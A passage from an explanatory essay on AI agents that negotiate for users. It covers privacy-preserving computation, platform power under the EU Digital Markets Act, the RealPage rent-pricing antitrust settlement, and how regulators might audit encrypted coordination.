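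The decision doesn't give Ana a right to delegate. The Ninth Circuit stated that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a website could close her account for using an agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other claims that are still possible, including breach of contract and interference with property. The law firm advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents visit. Muse runs on Meta's infrastructure, so a court might treat it differently from Comet. The ruling gives developers a legal reason to run agents on users' devices, which would also be better for privacy.

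### The case for a company in the middle

An orchestrator is much cheaper to run because an ordinary program could match 512 pairs in well under a second, while MPC takes far more time and data to do the same. An orchestrator may also find better matches, because it can read vague wishes with the best available model and learn from which flatmates stayed together.

Fraud is easier to stop when someone can see all the data. An operator might notice that thirty accounts share one payment card, or that Ana's agent has entered seven different limits in a minute. People also know whom to blame when something goes wrong. Matt Robb could complain to Meta about Muse's pricing error. If two agents from different developers had made the deal through three MPC servers, he might have struggled to find out who was at fault.

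In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, MIT researcher Peyman Shahidi says people use human intermediaries because they cost less than doing the work oneself, know things the customer doesn't, or have handled the same kind of transaction many more times. He expects AI agents to be useful for the same reasons. An agent whose maker has seen a million flat searches would have an advantage over one that has seen only Ana's.

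Only some of these advantages require a company to read people's data. For now, it must do so to keep costs low and interpret vague wishes well, unless a TEE can be trusted. Fraud control mostly requires knowing that each participant is a different person, which blind-signed tickets can establish without revealing anyone's calendar. To limit repeated runs, a company only needs to count them. It can also accept legal responsibility for a service whose data it can't see, although disputes would be harder to investigate.

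Kapoor and colleagues agree that a decentralised market would be riskier. They propose credentials for agents and independent clearinghouses that secure transactions and provide a remedy for misconduct, much as payment networks do. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But payment networks suggest that a company doing one job may still gain a platform's power. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Visa for monopolising debit payments, alleging that its network carried more than 60% of US debit transactions and earned over $7 billion a year in fees.

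### Encrypted messages with one dominant owner

WhatsApp has encrypted its users' conversations end to end since 2016, so Meta can't read what Ana writes to Ben there. Even so, WhatsApp has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, according to a preliminary finding in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

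On 15 October 2025, Meta used its control over access to ban rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI. It readmitted them on 4 March 2026 for a fee that, in the European Commission's preliminary view, had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days while the investigation continues. This was only the second emergency order under the EU's current antitrust procedure.

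Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that European businesses buying the same service are paying for, according to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The order can last until June 2029, and ignoring it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. The Commission has since published the full text. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee restored real access.

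Meta did all this without reading private messages. WhatsApp is powerful because nearly everyone's contacts use it, and encryption neither created nor reduced that power. A matching service that used PSI or MPC could become dominant in the same way, then decide whose agents may use it.

A platform can also use privacy rules against its competitors. Since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it applied this rule. The authority accepted the rule's privacy aim but found that Apple made consent needlessly complicated for other companies' apps and treated its own data collection more leniently. An orchestrator could similarly declare that only its own agents are private enough to join.

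### Europe's interoperability rules

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for a few very large companies that it calls gatekeepers. Under the act, WhatsApp must exchange messages with rival services that ask, while keeping the encryption. Ben could then leave WhatsApp for one of these services and still message Ana. The first services to connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, were small newcomers.

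Agents depend more on the phone's operating system. On Android, which 60% of EU mobile users have, Google's Gemini has full access to important features, while rival assistants have only limited access. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued binding measures to end this difference, described in its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). People will be able to start another company's assistant by voice and have it act inside their apps, for example to book a taxi. They should begin to see the changes in July 2027.

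A second set of measures takes effect in January 2027 and requires Google to share search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The data must be anonymised first, and Google may assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk. The Commission is weakening the power of pooled data by giving more companies a copy, whereas PSI and MPC weaken it by preventing any company from holding the pooled data.

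Google also keeps some control over Android. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the final decision places five features behind a certification scheme that Google runs, which the Commission's April draft did not allow. This resembles Zhang and Xu's certified delegation, except that the platform does the certifying. Google could reject an unsafe assistant or delay a good one, and outsiders might struggle to tell which it had done.

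Companies can also respond by withholding products. Apple left its new Siri AI out of the EU launch of iOS 27 because of the same interoperability rules, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026).

The DMA applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The company behind Instinct isn't one of them, so the act doesn't require it to let Ana's assistant talk to Ben's if he uses a different service. By the time such a network is large enough to qualify, most of the people Ana deals with might already have joined it.

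## Who can check coordination that outsiders cannot see?

If Ana's and Ben's agents deal directly under encryption, no company can exploit their data or notice when a deal harms someone else. Finding a free hour they share harms nobody, but suppose twenty landlords' agents use MPC to compute the average rent at which tenants renewed last week. No landlord sees another's leases, yet each learns how far it can raise its own rents without losing tenants to cheaper rivals. Ana, who is looking for a flat, pays more because of a calculation she took no part in. Cryptographers would still call the protocol secure, because the landlords learn only the average, as they would from an ideal trusted party.

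### Forethought's case for building it anyway

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* discusses this problem at length. It is part of a series by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, that began with *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It describes tools including AI delegates that bargain through a neutral mediator, cheap AI arbitration of disputes, and auditors that check confidential records without disclosing them.

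Forethought expects such tools to raise productivity, help countries avoid wars and help large groups resist exploitation by small ones. It thinks AI companies that cannot coordinate will race each other, and that better tools might let them agree to be cautious. The harms it names include "price-setting, crime rings, and even coup plots", and AI companies colluding against everyone else. It also worries that people will behave more selfishly if automated deals replace social ties that reward decency.

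Forethought still favours building some versions of these tools. It thinks the benefits are very large, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. It also expects someone to build them anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions spread. Some uses, such as openly run group discussions, leave little room for abuse.

The claim that someone will build these tools anyway is a better reason to shape them than to speed them up. Whether society can organise against abuse depends on who gains most from the tools. Forethought notes that small cliques already find it easier to act together, so easier coordination might help large groups catch up. Secrecy may not have the same effect, because a cartel needs it for as long as it lasts, while tenants who need privacy to organise eventually make their demands in public. Forethought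 calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

Forethought also sees a dilemma in what it calls background networking, in which AI helpers look for people who ought to meet. Each helper turns its user's posts, searches and chatbot history into a private profile of wishes, and a registry makes the profiles searchable. Companies and governments can use a widely readable registry for surveillance or exploitation, but criminals can use one that nobody can read to find each other. A registry that cannot read its entries could not distinguish Ana's search for a flatmate from a landlord's search for others willing to keep rents above 1,500. Forethought suggests a filter that decides who sees which data, though someone would have to write its rules, and Forethought says it is not sure how best to solve the problem.

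### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords, then used this private data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

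The government made three claims under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law:

- RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share and use sensitive data.
- They unlawfully agreed to use software that aligned competitors' rents.
- RealPage monopolised the market for this software, or tried to, because rivals could not compete without collecting similar data.

According to the complaint, the software aligned rents partly by limiting how low its recommendations could go. If competitors' rents for a type of flat ranged from 1,000 to 1,200, for example, it would not recommend less than 1,000 but could recommend more than 1,200. The complaint also quotes an executive as saying that "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" (Fortune, 2024). RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". It pointed out that landlords could reject its recommendations, but the government replied that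 doing so often meant talking to a RealPage pricing adviser first (Fox 5 New York, *DoJ accuses RealPage of scheme to help landlords hike rents*).

The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. The main terms are these:

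- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own private data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in force.
- Its existing models may not use such data to learn price patterns for any area smaller than a state.
- If the software can go 5% above the top of the market range, it must be able to go 5% below the bottom. In the example, that means 1,260 and 950.

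One critic said the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing", according to Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*. Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem. Because the case never went to trial, the court did not decide whether RealPage had broken the law.

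Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers. A Tennessee court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in those cases, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the federal deal, WSOC-TV reported. RealPage has won a preliminary injunction against a New York law on rent-setting software, and the state has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

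### If nobody had pooled the data

Customers sued Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same price-recommendation program from Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the customers in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. Judge Bea (2025) wrote that the hotels would "undoubtedly" have broken the law by agreeing among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But the customers alleged only that each hotel had bought the software independently. According to Mondaq, the court indicated that its analysis might have changed if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them.

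If RealPage had used only each landlord's own data, the claim about sharing would have disappeared, and the monopoly claim would have lost its main support. The claim about aligned rents could have survived, but under the Ninth Circuit's ruling the government would probably have needed evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other. The ruling does not bind the North Carolina court that heard the RealPage case. The American Antitrust Institute argues that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices.

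Encryption would make much less difference. If the landlords had split their data between servers and computed the same recommendations under MPC, no company could have read the leases, but every recommendation would still have depended on competitors' private data. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using such data when it recommends rents, apart from the narrow exceptions. It also bars RealPage from giving the data to other landlords through its software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". These terms bind only RealPage, but they follow from the department's broader principle that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' private data. Neither case tested that principle on encrypted data.

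The Danish sugar-beet auction also computed a price from competitors' private information, but both the farmers buying contracts and those selling them took part in the calculation. Renters had no say in RealPage's calculation.

### Inspecting the company and its code

Under the settlement, a monitor chosen by the Justice Department and approved by the court oversees RealPage for three years, at RealPage's expense. The monitor can read the software's code, interview staff and obtain documents that show how the company trains its models. Employees may talk to the monitor without fear of reprisal, and RealPage's top lawyer must certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the rules.

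The monitor can catch software that uses forbidden data, but can only inspect a company that someone has already accused. The settlement also allows the government to share the findings outside the executive branch only in legal proceedings or where the law requires it, and the monitor must warn RealPage before answering a subpoena. These limits protect trade secrets, but renters have no automatic right to read the reports.

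Forethought describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. It reads one side's records, answers questions that both agreed beforehand, states whether it had good access to the data, and then deletes everything. A regulator could ask such an auditor whether any rent depended on a competitor's private data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the auditor must be very reliable and able to recognise fake records.

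If agents dealt with each other without a central company, there would be no company like RealPage to inspect. A court could still order the software's developer to show its code and the participants to show their contracts and emails. Much of the government's evidence was of this kind, such as the executive's remark and the discussions at RealPage's user meetings.

### Proving that a rule was followed

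A zero-knowledge proof could let a regulator check a calculation without seeing the inputs. Suppose a bargaining service promises to split the difference between buyers and sellers, and a regulator wants to check that it does. This example divides the limits by 10 to keep the numbers small, so Ana's limit of 60 becomes 6 and Ben's limit of 100 becomes 10. Each calculation is reduced to its remainder after division by 47.

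1. Each agent picks a random number and publishes a commitment, which is 2 to the power of the limit times 3 to the power of the random number. Ana's agent picks 4, and 2⁶ × 3⁴ leaves 14. Ben's picks 7, and 2¹⁰ × 3⁷ leaves 32.
2. The service announces a price of 8, so the two limits should add up to 16. The agents reveal that their random numbers add up to 11, but not the numbers themselves.
3. The regulator multiplies the commitments. 14 × 32 = 448, which leaves 25.
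4. The regulator works out 2¹⁶ × 3¹¹, which also leaves 25, so the price is right.

The check works because multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents. If the service had announced 9, the last step would have left 6. The regulator learns that the limits add up to 160, which it could already work out from the price, but cannot tell 60 and 100 from 50 and 110. Real systems use numbers so large that an agent can't find a second limit that matches its commitment. For longer rules, a proof system breaks the program into many small additions and multiplications and checks them all.

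Such proofs would expose a service that secretly favoured sellers, or pricing software that did not run the program its maker had described. They can't show whether the inputs were true, where they came from, or whether the rule is fair. A cartel could also use them. Cartels often break down because members secretly undercut the agreed price, and a proof that every member had charged at least 1,500 would let them police each other without opening their books. A regulator would therefore have to examine the rule as well as the proof.

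### Records that a court or both sides can open

Ana's and Ben's agents could keep an encrypted record of their deal and split the key among Ana, Ben and a trustee so that any two of them can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 5. The agents pick a random number, 4, and add it to the key once for Ana's share, twice for Ben's and three times for the trustee's, which gives 9, 13 and 17. If Ana and the trustee combine their shares, the difference is 8, which is twice the random number. The random number is therefore 4, and the key is 9 − 4 = 5. Real systems also take remainders, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

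With this arrangement, Ana and Ben can open the record if both consent. If Ben's payment bounces and he refuses to consent, Ana can ask the trustee, who might act only on a court order. Landlords who fix prices would never ask, so a court would need a different arrangement. For example, any two of three independent trustees could open the record without the participants' consent.

These records help once somebody suspects a problem. They would give a person like Matt Robb evidence of what his agent had agreed to. But renters who don't know that their landlords are coordinating will not ask a court to investigate. The agents must also record their inputs, because the messages exchanged under MPC don't reveal them. This requirement conflicts with the use of mediators in TEEs, which protect people by deleting the conversation.

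The biggest danger is that the records become another store of private data. A government could demand them in bulk, and a thief could try to steal the trustees' shares. Something similar happened in 2004 and 2005, when intruders misused the lawful interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

### Publishing the rules

Agents could also use only calculations whose rules are public. If RealPage had published its code, a tenants' association could have noticed that it kept recommendations from falling below the market range but not from rising above it. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could then confirm that the agents had run the published version.

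Publishing the rules lets outsiders spot those that are plainly harmful, but not harm that depends on who uses them. An average of rents, for example, is useful to a researcher but dangerous when shared among twenty competing landlords. Publication also works badly for language models, because nobody can read a rule in billions of parameters, although outsiders can test a model's answers. Competitors could also abuse published rules, since landlords who know each other's pricing formulas can predict each other's rents without exchanging any data. And if a platform kept the list of approved calculations, it could leave out those that suited its rivals.

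### Limiting the size of groups

The share of the market that companies control together matters more than the number of companies. A cap on the number of participants would stop fifty large landlords from setting rents in one calculation, but in a small town three landlords might be enough to control the market. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in three of the state's metropolitan areas.

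Capping the number of participants would also weaken privacy, because an average reveals less about each person when more people contribute. With a cap of ten, colleagues comparing their pay would have less protection, while five firms that dominate an industry could still coordinate.

Whoever sets or enforces the cap could also abuse it. Checking that each participant is a separate person or firm gives power to the issuers of credentials. A government could also set the limit low enough to prevent a strike or a protest, and Forethought notes that tyrants have long tried to restrict people's ability to network. A rule aimed at competing sellers would do less damage. The RealPage settlement contains such a rule. If a building is too new to have enough data of its own, the software may use data from another owner's building only if that building is in a different metropolitan area.

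### The right to confer in private

Civil libertarians can object that people don't need a regulator's permission to talk. Nobody would expect Ana and Ben to file a record of arranging a meeting or haggling over a bicycle in a café, and using agents shouldn't change that. People who organise against someone powerful need privacy most. In 1958, in *NAACP v. Alabama*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership lists, because members who had been exposed had faced dismissal and threats. A default rule that every agent's dealings must be open to inspection would expose tenants, union members and whistleblowers to similar risks.

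This reply is much stronger for people than for companies. Competing firms have no right to agree on prices in private, and the law can require them to keep records without requiring the same of Ana and Ben. Forethought's proposal for democratic oversight makes the same distinction. An AI system would compare an institution's public statements with its internal records and flag contradictions, and people would review the serious ones without reading everything else. Forethought's example is the UK Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that better oversight could have prevented.

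Crime rings and coup plots are harder to check because they are made up of private individuals. Exempting individuals also protects plotters, so investigators would have to rely on informants, seized devices and visible actions. Outsiders can see more of price-fixing because customers know what they pay. Renters began suing RealPage and its clients in late 2022, well over a year before the Justice Department did.
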